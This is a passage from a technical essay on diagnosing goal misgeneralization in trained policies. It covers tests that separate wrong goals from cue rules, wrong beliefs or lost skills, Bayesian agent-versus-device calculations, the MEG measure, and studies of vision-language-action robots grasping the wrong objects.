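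Another task required models to plan and build two towers while the environment sometimes changed their actions at random or showed them irrelevant text. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes, but they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect when they only had to build a specified arrangement, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower relative to their skills. Testing only the full task wouldn't have revealed this difference.

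The same approach could help with a failed game agent. One would test separately whether the agent can see the coin in its new position, reach a given place and avoid obstacles. If it does badly at the intended task but scores close to 1, it lacks the necessary skills. If it scores close to 0, it has skills that it isn't using for the intended goal. It may then be worth recalculating the score with the proxy goal's reward. A high score would show that the policy's behaviour serves the proxy well, but a cue rule that leads to the same place would score just as highly.

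The score also depends on the model knowing how to combine its skills, and on small tasks needing less goal-directedness than large ones. It covers only the goal given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model trained to keep its answers short might take few measurements because of that training.

A policy can also have the necessary skills but represent its surroundings incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been optimal in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since there are only four possible moves, but many of the mistakes may have come from a wrong belief about the grid.

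### An order for the tests

1. Write down what each explanation predicts before running a test. Choose a different test if the predictions are the same.
2. Test the necessary skills in the new layout, with the cue and the outcome still together. If the policy fails, look for a lost ability first.
3. Separate the cue from the outcome, with both in plain view. Repeat this in several layouts, and measure how often the policy would reach each place by accident.
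4. Block the route to whatever the policy now goes to. If it has memory, also hide its target after it has seen it. Run each test again with the wall or screen where it shouldn't matter.
5. Make the outcome worthless if the policy can observe the change and has had a chance to learn what it means.
6. Use misleading feedback only if the policy has memory and responds to feedback in other situations.
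7. Stop when only one explanation fits, or when the remaining ones predict the same behaviour in every test that is practical to run. In the second case, report all of them.

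## Calculating which description fits better

Another way to choose between a cue rule and a goal is to calculate how probable each makes the observed behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) developed a method for this in *Agents and Devices*. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, for example "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description names an outcome and assumes the system acts, more or less competently, to bring it about. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat both as descriptions an observer can apply to any system.

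### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so the method averages over each group. Let τ be the actions the system took, given what it observed. Each device *d* has a prior weight *w*<sub>*d*</sub>, each goal *u* has a prior weight *w*<sub>*u*</sub>, and the weights in each group add up to 1:

*M*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *w*<sub>*d*</sub> *P*(τ | *d*)

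*M*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *w*<sub>*u*</sub> *P*(τ | *u*)

If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

*P*(agent | τ) = *M*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) / (*M*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) + *M*<sub>dev</sub>(τ))

The weights stop either group from winning just by including an option to fit any behavior. An observer who allows 100 goals can give each one a weight of only about 1/100.

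In the gridworld that Orseau and colleagues used, a device responds to its last action and the kind of cell in front of it. This pair is its context. For each context, the device has fixed probabilities of taking each of the *A* available actions, and the observer knows nothing about them in advance. Averaging over all the possible probabilities gives:

*M*<sub>dev</sub> = ∏<sub>*c*</sub> [ (*A* − 1)! × ∏<sub>*i*</sub> *T*<sub>*c,i*</sub>! / (*T*<sub>*c*</sub> + *A* − 1)! ]

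Here *T*<sub>*c*</sub> is the number of times context *c* came up, and *T*<sub>*c,i*</sub> is the number of those times the system took action *i*. With four actions, a context that comes up once contributes a factor of 1/4. If the system takes the same action every time, a context that comes up twice contributes 1/10, and one that comes up three times contributes 1/20. These are higher than 1/16 and 1/64, the factors if each action always had probability 1/4, because the observer comes to expect the same action again.

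An agent takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε, so the method averages over all values from 0 to 1:

*P*(τ | *u*) = ∏<sub>best steps</sub> 1/*b*<sub>*k*</sub> × ∏<sub>other steps</sub> 1/(*A* − *b*<sub>*k*</sub>) × 1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *T*<sup>+</sup>)]

*T* is the number of steps, *T*<sup>+</sup> is the number of steps where the policy took a best action, and *b*<sub>*k*</sub> is the number of actions that tied for best at step *k*. C(*T*, *T*<sup>+</sup>) is the number of ways to choose *T*<sup>+</sup> steps out of *T*. A perfect run without ties therefore has a likelihood of 1/(*T* + 1).

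A thermostat can be described as a device that starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The agent description fits the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, much better, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights. Yet the network is purely reactive, so a high probability for the agent description doesn't show that a system plans internally.

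Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths that an experimenter steered through a grid with four coloured balloons, and they allowed only the balloons as goals. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 makes one description about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| Path | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
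| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

An inefficient route can still look like an agent's if the balloon is hard to reach. The path that changed direction halfway counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals in that calculation. Without switching, the agent figure is 92.1 and the device description fits better.

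### Definition 2.1 and its test

Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to formally define goal misgeneralization. Their Definition 2.1 requires that the policy earn low reward in the new environment and that *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) on average over the paths it takes there, where *p*<sub>agt</sub> and *p*<sub>dev</sub> are the same two mixtures under different names. If the policy meets this definition, the same calculation ranks the goals it might be pursuing, because each goal's probability is proportional to its prior weight times the path's likelihood under that goal.

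They tried the definition on four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid, allowing every accessible square as a goal:

| Kind of path | −log *p*<sub>agt</sub> | −log *p*<sub>dev</sub> | Probability of an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralized goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

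The definition sorts all four paths as intended, but the test was easy. Langosco and colleagues scripted the paths rather than taking them from trained networks. For the misgeneralized goal, they drew the shortest route to the goal's old square, which is exactly what their model of an agent predicts. For the capability failure, the path moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the old route, which it then followed to the end. They did not calculate the mixtures for their CoinRun or maze agents. They concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They therefore based their claim that the CoinRun agent pursued a wrong goal on how its behaviour looked, not on their formula.

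### The lamp room

The room with the lamp and charger is small enough to do the calculation by hand. This time the lamp stays at the opposite end of the row from the robot, as in training. The robot can move up, down, left or right. A device responds to its last action and the square ahead, which may be empty, a wall or the lamp. The start counts as a separate context because there is no last action yet. Any of the 25 squares could be the goal, and each gets equal weight.

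Suppose the robot drives straight to the lamp in four steps. Only "right" brings it closer at each step, so there are no ties and the likelihood is 1/5. Multiplying by the weight of the lamp square, 1/25, gives 1/125. For devices, the start contributes 1/4, moving right twice with an empty cell ahead contributes 1/10, and moving right with the lamp ahead contributes 1/4. The product is 1/160. The probability of an agent is (1/125) / (1/125 + 1/160), or about 0.56, which is close to even.

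If we now wall off the third column except for its top square, 21 possible goals remain. The robot drives up two squares, across four and down two. At three of the eight steps another action would have been just as good, so the likelihood is 1/9 × 1/8, and multiplying by the weight of 1/21 gives 1/1,512. For a device, five contexts come up once each and one (moving right with an empty cell ahead) comes up three times, which gives (1/4)<sup>5</sup> × 1/20, or 1/20,480. The probability of an agent therefore rises to 0.93.

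A robot following a simple cue rule would instead drive one square right and push against the wall. If it pushes for seven steps, the device likelihood is 1/4 × 1/120. For an agent whose goal is to be at the lamp, seven of the eight steps are errors.

| Run | Agent with the lamp as its goal | Devices | Probability of an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight walk | 1/125 | 1/160 | 0.56 |
| Detour | 1/1,512 | 1/20,480 | 0.93 |
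| Seven pushes against the wall | 1/6,613,488 | 1/480 | 0.00007 |

These figures include only one possible goal, the lamp. If the robot is rewarded for each step it spends on its goal square, including the other squares as possible goals raises the probability that it is an agent to about 0.70 for the straight walk and 0.98 for the detour. The detour's probability rises because the two squares below the lamp explain the path as well as the lamp does. The run ends at the lamp, so an observer can't tell whether the robot would have continued past it. By this calculation, a robot that takes the detour is almost certainly an agent, but the lamp accounts for only about a third of that probability.

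Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise this as a general problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask how a measure could distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. In the lamp room a longer run would help, but in a larger environment there will always be a more specific goal that nobody has tested.

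### How the observer's choices change the answer

The result depends on which goals are allowed. With only four candidate goals, as in the balloon grid, the lamp has a weight of 1/4, and the same straight walk gives 0.89 instead of 0.56.

The effect on the robot at the wall is more worrying. If every square can be a goal, so can the square where the robot is stuck. A robot with that goal should drive one square right and then stay there, which it can do by pushing against the wall. This goal gives 1/9 × 1/21, or 1/189, against 1/480 for devices, so the probability of an agent jumps from almost zero to about 0.72. If reaching the goal ends the run, this explanation no longer works and the probability drops to about 0.03. Langosco and colleagues also allowed every accessible square as a goal and gave a reward for being on it. Under a literal reading of their definition, a policy jammed against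 a wall could count as competently pursuing the wrong goal. Their test didn't reveal this because its example of a capability failure moved at random.

**Which devices to allow.** If devices can't tell the lamp from an empty cell, they have one fewer context to learn on the straight walk. Their likelihood doubles to 1/80, and the probability of an agent falls to 0.39. The result for the detour doesn't change.

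More seriously, none of these devices can detect the lamp from a distance, although the suspected cue rule was "step toward the lamp whenever it is in sight". A fairer comparison would use devices that respond to the lamp's compass direction. Under this device class, the straight walk has a likelihood of 1/35, and the probability of an agent is 0.22. The detour has a likelihood of 1/11,200, and the probability of an agent is still 0.88. So the detour is good evidence against this kind of cue rule too, but the straight walk is not. Anyone using the method should check that the device class contains the cue rule they suspect.

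Orseau and colleagues also consider the widest possible class, which contains every computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs contain a planner, so any agent can be rewritten as a device whose program is longer by only a fixed amount. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with simplicity. Penalising slow programs helps, but it gives agents an unfair advantage, because the method doesn't penalise them for the computing time that planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising complicated goals twice as heavily, which seems ad hoc. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents by starting with a well-defined class of each.

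Many people would not start with even odds that a small robot is an agent. If the observer's prior probability is only 10%, seeing the robot walk straight raises it to 12%, while seeing it take the detour raises it to 60%.

**Errors and repetition.** Repeating an uninformative test many times can produce a misleadingly high probability, even though more data usually makes the prior matter less. Suppose the robot repeats the straight walk ten times. A habit of driving right would produce all ten runs, so they shouldn't make a goal much more likely than one run did. The formulas nevertheless raise the probability of an agent from 0.56 to more than 0.9999, because the observer has to learn only one error rate for an agent but separate probabilities in each context for a device. If devices also had a single error rate, the probability would settle at about 0.72 however often the robot repeated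 the walk.

Depending on these choices, the figure for the straight walk ranges from 0.12 to nearly 1. The figure for the detour stays at 0.88 or above under each change except the sceptical prior. The calculation is most useful after a diagnostic test, when it can show how strongly the result favours one explanation, but it can't replace the test.

### Measuring goals against random behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a policy by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

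To get predictions from a goal, they use the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving a given average score. In the gridworlds considered here, such a policy prefers actions with better expected outcomes, and a number β sets how strongly. They choose the β that best predicts the actual policy π:

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ( ln π<sub>β</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) − ln(1/*A*) ) ]

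Here *U* is the goal, π<sub>β</sub> is the predicted policy, and *a*<sub>*t*</sub> and *s*<sub>*t*</sub> are the action and situation at step *t*. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

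MEG avoids some of the arbitrary choices above. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change it, and a policy scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. But MEG doesn't compare the goal with a device description. On the straight walk in the lamp room, a robot with a habit of driving right would get the maximum score, 4 × ln 4 or about 5.5, just like a robot that wanted to reach the lamp. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

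If nobody knows the goal, researchers can search a class of goals for the one with the highest score. A test of this used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where wind can blow the agent off a cliff. As the target widened from one square to four, the score for the designers' goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The best policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares described it better than the designers' goal did.

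MEG's main limitation for diagnosing a broken correlation is that it scores behaviour only in the situations where the observer collects it. In training, a proxy goal may predict the policy as well as the intended goal does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under deliberate changes to the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that to future work. The choice of variables also matters, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. They therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little.

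### What researchers have run on large models

Orseau et al., Langosco et al., and MacDermott et al. all made their calculations in small gridworlds. Researchers working with large models have measured somewhat different things.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy counts as goal-directed if the second procedure is much more likely to produce it than the first. They train a classifier to estimate the ratio of the two probabilities, so they don't have to list all the goals and devices.

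They had to use a looser analogy for the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies on maths problems, correcting some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on only one or ten random tokens. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell these copies apart, even after fine-tuning on a different set of problems. The kind of training signal therefore leaves a detectable trace, but this doesn't show that any of the copies had a goal.

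Everitt and colleagues object that measures like MEG equate goal-directedness with performance, so an agent that tries hard but lacks skill gets a low score. Their own score, which they tested on Gemini, GPT and Claude models in early 2025, corrects for skill but, like MEG, has no device description.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, come closer to separating the explanations in a diagnosis. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate a text grid with a key and a locked door. They used the model's internal activity to estimate what it believed about its position, the key and the door, and they used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much it valued each state.

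The inferred values predicted 45.2% of the model's actions in held-out data, or 29.2% when it had to act before reasoning. Guessing among four actions would get 25%. Arghal and colleagues found that the same model chose an optimal action 98.7% of the time in similar grids, so assuming that it was trying to reach the goal square would probably have predicted its actions much better. The inferred values may have done badly because the method looks only one step ahead and restricts values to a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. A low score can therefore result from a poor model of the agent as easily as from the agent's lack of a goal.

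Okcu and colleagues also calculated how much value the model lost by not choosing the best action, judged by its own inferred preferences and estimated beliefs. This belief-action gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.27 with reasoning, although the estimated beliefs became less certain. In three cases the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. An observer who saw only the path might have guessed that the model hadn't noticed the wall.

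## Robots that act skilfully on the wrong object

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually train a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, to predict the movements in recorded demonstrations. When asked for one object, these robots often grasp another cleanly. Their training is mostly behavioural cloning, which suggests that they are responding to a spurious cue, as earlier cloned policies did, but a smooth reach to an object looks more like the pursuit of a goal.

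One way to test whether the robot is replaying a remembered movement is to move the wrong object. If it is, its gripper will close where the object used to be. If the robot follows the object to a new position, it isn't replaying a fixed movement, and a wrong goal becomes more plausible.

### Why training allows it

In many robot datasets each scene comes with a single task, so the image almost gives away the instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, calculate how little a policy would lose by ignoring the instruction altogether. Let *a* be the action, *v* the image and ℓ the instruction. The entropy *H*(ℓ | *v*) measures how uncertain the instruction remains for someone who has seen the image, and they assume it is at most a small number ε. The lowest possible training loss is *H*(*a* | *v*, ℓ) for a policy that uses both inputs and *H*(*a* | *v*) for a policy that uses only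 the image. The difference is:

*H*(*a* | *v*) − *H*(*a* | *v*, ℓ) = *H*(ℓ | *v*) − *H*(ℓ | *v*, *a*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*) ≤ ε

The first step holds because, given the image, the instruction provides as much information about the action as the action does about the instruction. The second step holds because *H*(ℓ | *v*, *a*) can't be negative.

Suppose 95 of every 100 frames show a scene that always came with the same instruction, and the other five show a scene that came with two instructions equally often. The image leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about the instruction in the 95 frames and 1 bit in the other five, so the average, ε, is 0.05 bits. An image-only policy might do the wrong task half the time in the ambiguous scene, but this would barely raise its average loss.

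Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about maze levels, this bound shows that training may allow the wrong policy, but not that training will produce one. Xu and colleagues argue that training tends toward the image-only policy because that policy is simpler, but their proof doesn't include this claim.

An experiment with LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, fits the bound fairly well. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced the instructions with unrelated sentences and counted how often policies still completed the original task. The ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite share one scene, so the starting image doesn't reveal the task. There the success rate of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. In the Object suite, where the layout usually reveals the task, it fell only from 98.2% to 64.9%, though even that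 drop shows that π0.5 wasn't relying on the image alone.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings. Each part varied little and the parts hardly overlapped, so a camera angle or background could reveal which part a recording came from, and therefore which tasks were likely. The researchers asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another part.

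For two equally large parts with no camera angles or tasks in common, they give the correlation between angle and task as 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the entropy of the angles and tasks within each part, in bits, summed over both parts. With one angle and one task in each part, *C* is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four equally common angles and four equally common tasks in each, *C* is 8 and the correlation is 1/3. But the angle still shows which part a recording belongs to, so it still rules out half the tasks. The correlation falls only because there is more variety that the angle doesn't predict. The angle becomes a less reliable cue only if the two parts share angles or tasks.

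Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot with π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They filmed demonstrations of one task from viewpoint A and of another from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints at test time, the robot succeeded 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and human judges no longer saw the robot doing the task that matched the viewpoint. More variety can also lower success. In simulation, giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint reduced another policy's success in the swapped test to zero.

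A policy can also rely too much on the instruction. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied demonstrations in which each instruction came with a narrow range of movements, so a policy could choose the movement from the instruction without learning to look for the object. They trained a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations and tested it with objects in new positions. The arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials when all the demonstrations used the same layout, and in 30 of 40 when they covered four layouts.

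Policies trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts, or none. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own angle, and then tested them with the angles swapped. When the angles differed most, π0.5 did the task that had been filmed from the current angle in training in every trial, and π0 did so in 99% of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it completed the task it was asked to do only 10% of the time, so avoiding the shortcut didn't mean it could follow the instruction.

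### Does the skill survive?

Jiang and colleagues also left the scene unchanged and named a different object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and usually picked it up. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 went for it in 94.2%.

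Before concluding that a policy ignored a changed instruction, researchers should check that the policy received it. Chen and colleagues had to correct how instructions reach the policy in LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with moved objects and changed instructions. π0.5 then completed an average of 28% of tasks with changed instructions in three suites, while Xu and colleagues' figures for the same suites average less than 1%. Xu and colleagues' copy of π0.5 may have differed from Chen and colleagues' in other ways, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found 29.6%, close to the corrected figure.

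A low success rate also doesn't show that the robot grasped the wrong object. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026), a simulated arm had to grasp one of five objects, such as an apple or a mug. The paper reports three measures separately: whether the arm held the named object at the end, whether it grasped anything at any point, and whether it finished within 5 cm of the named object. The table gives percentages for SmolVLA. In the last two rows, each object appeared in three of five regions during training and was tested either in those regions or in the other two.

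| Object placement | Held named object | Grasped anything | Finished near named object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 4 × 6 cm regions | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Within 8 × 12 cm regions | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Within 12 × 16 cm regions | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere on the table | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Object in a familiar region | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| Object in an unfamiliar region | 0 | 31 | 2 |

The last row is the best evidence of a skilful grasp aimed at the wrong object. The arm almost never finished near the named object, but it grasped something in 31% of trials. In the second and third rows, the arm nearly always reached the right area but often failed to grasp anything, which is a loss of ability. The robot's ability is also in doubt when objects could be placed anywhere. With one object on the table, and so no wrong object to choose, SmolVLA held it at the end of just 15% of trials. Training on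 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 didn't improve its results with five objects.

*Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that π0.5 keeps its skill. The researchers tested it on eight LIBERO tasks that changed one element of a familiar task. When they moved the gripper to a position beside the instructed object from which demonstrated grasps usually began, then let the unchanged policy take over, grasp success rose from 64.5% to 95.8%. In a related test with a fuller version of their system, they replaced the policy's actions after this point with a fixed routine of descending and closing the gripper. Grasp success fell from 98.6% to 44.0%, so the policy was contributing more than a simple downward grab.

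### What happens when objects move

Zhang, Li and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in five LIBERO tasks, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs they tested almost always closed it at the requested object's original position, where the other object now stood. The exception, π0.5, reached the requested object in 42 of 200 trials.

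Either the scene or the instruction could have sent the arm to the old place. To find out which, the researchers kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. SmolVLA and two other models went to where the scene's original target stood. But π0, a variant called π0-FAST, and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, although it was now somewhere else.

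This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly went for the original object. The choice of scenes may explain the apparent conflict. If the original target stands where the newly requested object stood in training, both shortcuts lead to the original target. The two groups may also have used differently trained copies of π0.5.

In either case, the robot seems to choose a place more than an object. After the objects are swapped, it goes to the familiar place and takes whatever is there. Chen and colleagues tested whether it adjusts its movement to that object. In the Object suite, π0.5 could follow its target when they shifted the target by 10 cm. When they swapped the objects and also shifted them, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position in all nine trials.

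This rules out replay of a fixed movement in those trials and is the most direct evidence for a wrong goal in these studies. It is still weak evidence, because the rule "go to the usual place, then close in on the nearest object" would produce the same nine results. A stronger test would move the wrong object much farther away and put a third object where it had been. The robot should go to the wrong object if that object is its goal, but take the replacement if it is guided by the place.

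Zhang, Li and colleagues tested larger distances, but they moved the *requested* object and left its old place empty. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on that object.

| Model | Moved less than 20 cm | Moved 20–30 cm | Moved more than 30 cm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
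| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The π models can adjust their movements, but mostly over short distances. OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA hardly adjusted at all, which is consistent with replaying movements from training. But the count doesn't show where their grippers closed, so a cue other than the object's old position could have guided them.

One experiment moved the gripper to the right object before π0.5 took over. If the policy had a lasting goal of getting a different object, it should have turned back toward that object. Instead, it nearly always grasped the object in front of it. This is evidence against such a goal, although some of the original failures may have been poor grasps of the right object.

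The remaining studies can't tell whether the arm would follow the wrong object:

| Study | What it recorded | Why it can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xing and colleagues | Which task the robot attempted, as judged by people | It did not move the wrong object separately |
| Jiang and colleagues | Which object the robot approached and picked up | The wrong object stayed where it was |
| Emukpere and colleagues | Grasps, and distance from the named object | It did not track which wrong object the arm approached |
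| Gerigk and colleagues | Where, or with which arm, the robot first closed its gripper | Tracking and replay can end at the same place |

Emukpere and colleagues describe smooth, confident grasps at seemingly arbitrary places, which sometimes caught an object by chance. This sounds more like replaying a learned motion than searching for a particular object.

### Competing routes to the action

The π models' tendency to go to the requested object's usual place could also come from the right goal and a wrong belief about where the object is, if they didn't recognise it in its new position.

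To check this, Zhang, Li and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much one part of the network's input draws on another. In π0.5, attention from the words naming a moved object to its new position was 6.4 times the average across the image. In π0, it was close to average. So π0 may not have located the object, while π0.5 probably had some information about where it was but usually went to the wrong place anyway.

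Attention alone doesn't show that this information affects the movement, so they blocked two routes from the instruction to the action. One passes through the image, where the instruction can pick out the named object, and the other goes directly to the part of the network that produces movements. For this test they left out grasps that a shortcut could explain, which gave π0.5 a baseline of 29 successful reaches in 200 trials with exchanged objects. Blocking the route through the image reduced successful reaches to 0, while blocking the direct route increased them to 64.

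With objects in their usual places, π0.5 still reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route. The route was therefore nearly unnecessary in familiar scenes, but it sent the arm the wrong way when objects were moved. The drop to 0 is harder to interpret because blocking exchange between image and instruction can also worsen performance on ordinary tasks.

One part of π0.5's computation favours the object's current position and another favours its old one, which doesn't fit the idea that π0.5 has a single mistaken belief about where the object is. Strengthening the first effect and removing the second, without retraining, raised success with moved objects in the Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8%. By Shah and colleagues' tuning test, this suggests that π0.5 often had the ability to do the intended task, though not with every object. The adjustment raised reaches for the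 milk from 0 to 46 of 50 trials but didn't help with the barbecue sauce, which the network seemed not to distinguish well by name.

The part of π0.5 that produces movement receives an internal record of the current image and instruction. Chen and colleagues replaced this record with one from another task. The robot arm finished nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none when the record was left unchanged, so the record helps choose the destination. The arm never completed the other task, but the replacement had also removed its live view of the scene. Because the record combined an image with an instruction, the experiment doesn't show whether it represented a desired object or a familiar movement.

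Gerigk and colleagues blocked attention one layer at a time in models trained with misleading camera angles, and measured how closely the models' internal activity resembled that of each training task. Image information pushed the early layers toward the action that matched the camera angle. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely reversed this in later layers, but in models that followed the angle, the correction was weak or absent. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, the resemblance correlated with how often the robot followed the wrong cue.

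Jiang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could almost perfectly identify the requested object from π0.5's internal activity, even though the robot usually went for another. But they took that activity from the positions of the instruction's words, so the result shows little more than that the network had kept the object's name. It doesn't show that the network had found the object or was trying to reach it. They also say their analyses don't establish what causes the failure.

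Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest why π0.5 can track an object near the familiar place but not turn toward one farther away. The part of the network that produces movement attends less to the requested object as the gripper gets farther from it. Vision may therefore correct the last part of a reach without changing its destination. If so, the policy adjusts its final approach somewhat flexibly, as we would expect if it had a goal, but the way it chooses a destination is closer to following a cue.

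## Locating the spurious feature inside the system

The robot studies traced a wrong destination to particular routes through networks that were not designed with a separate part for the goal. Diagnosis is easier when a system has one. For example, a planner might have three parts that an engineer can inspect separately. Perception estimates the current situation from camera images. A model of consequences predicts the outcome of each possible plan. A reward function scores those outcomes, and the planner carries out the plan with the highest score.

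A planner like this compares outcomes before every move, so it isn't following a cue rule. It can still contain a spurious feature, and the effect depends on which part contains it. Suppose the robot in the lamp room is such a planner, and someone moves the lamp away from the charger:

- If the reward function gives points for being under a lamp, the robot has a wrong goal. It sees the charger, steers well and drives to the lamp anyway.
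- If the reward function gives points for charging, but perception marks a charger wherever a lamp hangs, the robot has a wrong belief. It also drives to the lamp.
- If the model of consequences uses the brightness of the floor to predict how far the wheels will roll, the robot loses an ability. Its predictions worked while the lamp always lit the same part of the floor, but now it overshoots and bumps into things.

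The last case has an exception, when the model of consequences is accurate about everything except one fact, such as predicting that lamps charge batteries. The driving tests couldn't distinguish this robot from one whose goal was the lamp, but an engineer who can read the parts doesn't need another test. The reward function scores battery level, and the model wrongly predicts that the level will rise under the lamp, so the robot has a wrong belief.

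### Two faults, one booking

The flight-booking assistant described by Shah and colleagues is simple enough to inspect completely. It reads each flight's three features correctly, so any fault must be in the weights.

Alice's two training choices put four constraints on the weights for cost (*c*), stops (*s*) and night flying (*n*). Two of the constraints are the same, which leaves three:

3*c* ≥ *s*, *n* ≥ *c* + *s*, *n* + *c* ≥ *s*

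Alice's weights, (−1, −5, −3), satisfy them, since −3 ≥ −5, −3 ≥ −6 and −4 ≥ −5. The learned weights, (1, −5, 2), also satisfy them, since 3 ≥ −5, 2 ≥ −4 and 3 ≥ −5.

Now suppose the next list has only nonstop flights. The table shows Alice's scores and those of two faulty assistants. The first has the learned weights. The second has Alice's weights but mistakes day flights for night flights and vice versa. This second assistant, which is not in Shah and colleagues' example, would also have matched both of her training choices.

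| Nonstop flight | Alice's score | Wrong weights (1, −5, 2) | Alice's weights, day and night swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost 3, day | −3 | 3 | −6 |
| Cost 4, day | −4 | 4 | −7 |
| Cost 5, night | −8 | 7 | −5 |

Both assistants book the night flight, which Alice would like least, one because it has the wrong goal and the other because it has a wrong belief. A list of night flights at different prices would tell them apart, because only the assistant with the wrong goal prefers to pay more.

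But no list of flights can separate some pairs of faults. An assistant that reads flights correctly and has the weights (−1, −5, 3) gives every flight exactly 3 points more than the assistant that swaps day and night does, so the two always make the same booking. Someone has to look inside the assistant to find out whether its goal or its belief is wrong.

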